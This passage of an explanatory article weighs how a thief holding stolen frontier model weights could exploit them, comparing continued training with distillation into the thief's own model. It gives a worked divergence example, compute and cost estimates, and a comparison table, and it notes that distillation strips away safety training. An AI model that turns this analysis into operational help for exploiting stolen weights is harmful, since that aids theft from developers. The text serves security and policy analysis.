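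The developer's next model is harder for a thief to match. The algorithmic progress described earlier roughly triples the effective compute behind frontier models each year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute itself grows fivefold. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 15 a year, or almost 4 in six months. They mostly describe pretraining, and post-training alone can improve a model a great deal on the same base, as it did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. But a thief who can only post-train would have to make up for everything the developer gains from a larger or better base.

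Instead of improving the stolen model, a thief could steal the next one. Banerjee thinks a thief might get only one chance, because the developer would tighten security after discovering the theft, but would not be surprised if the thief got many.

### Using the stolen model as a teacher

A developer with its own model can train it to imitate the stolen one, a method called distillation. This lets the developer keep its own architecture, software and tasks.

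In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which for each token is

D = sum over possible tokens of p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. A student that gives each 50% differs from the teacher by 0.51. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the difference falls to 0.04. Every token provides a correction, and the developer doesn't need a verifier to check whether the answer was right.

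*DeepSeek-V4* describes a pipeline that already works this way. DeepSeek trained separate models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then distilled them into one model. A lab with such a pipeline could add a stolen model as another teacher. DeepSeek's teachers presumably use the same tokenizer as the student, but a stolen model would probably use a different one, so its token probabilities would not line up with the student's. The lab would have to convert them approximately, or have the stolen model write answers for the student to imitate.

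Scoring an answer takes much less compute than writing one, but the teacher can only score what the current student has written. For this reason, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which covers a much smaller model, describes running distillation synchronously, although its earlier reinforcement learning stage was asynchronous. Both stages ran on 24 GPUs.

A thief has better access to the teacher model than a company that distils it through its public service. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, explains that such a company usually sees only the outputs, while someone with the weights can also use the model's probabilities and internal activity. However, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that copying through a service requires no theft and runs on the victim's chips. A thief has to supply the chips, though at RAND's price of half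 a cent per thousand tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost only $50,000. Stolen weights also become more useful as distillation through a service gets harder, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American companies and the US government are clamping down on it.

| | Continue training the stolen model | Distil it into the holder's own model |
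|---|---|---|
| Code for the stolen architecture | For generation and training, with closely matching probabilities | For generation or scoring only |
| Memory for the stolen model, at a trillion parameters | About 20 terabytes, plus the generator's copies | 1 to 2 terabytes per copy |
| Tasks | Prompts and reliable graders | Prompts |
| Likely limit | Quality of tasks and amount of compute | Roughly the teacher's ability, until the holder adds its own reinforcement learning |
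| Public release | The developer might recognize its model | Harder to trace, because the architecture and weights are the holder's |

A public release would bring in users, which a secret model lacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, models distilled without permission keep strong coding abilities but little, if any, of the original model's safety training, so a distilled model's refusals would depend on how its new developer trained it.

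Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* examines using an older model as a teacher to save compute early in training, and concludes that the benefit is limited. But a stolen model would be better than any the holder already had. A lab that is three to six months behind would probably do better to distill the stolen model into its own than to continue training it, because the lab can start with the system it already has and later continue its own reinforcement learning from a higher level. Continuing to train the stolen model makes more sense if it is much larger than any the lab has trained, because distillation can't transfer all of a large model's capabilities to a small one.
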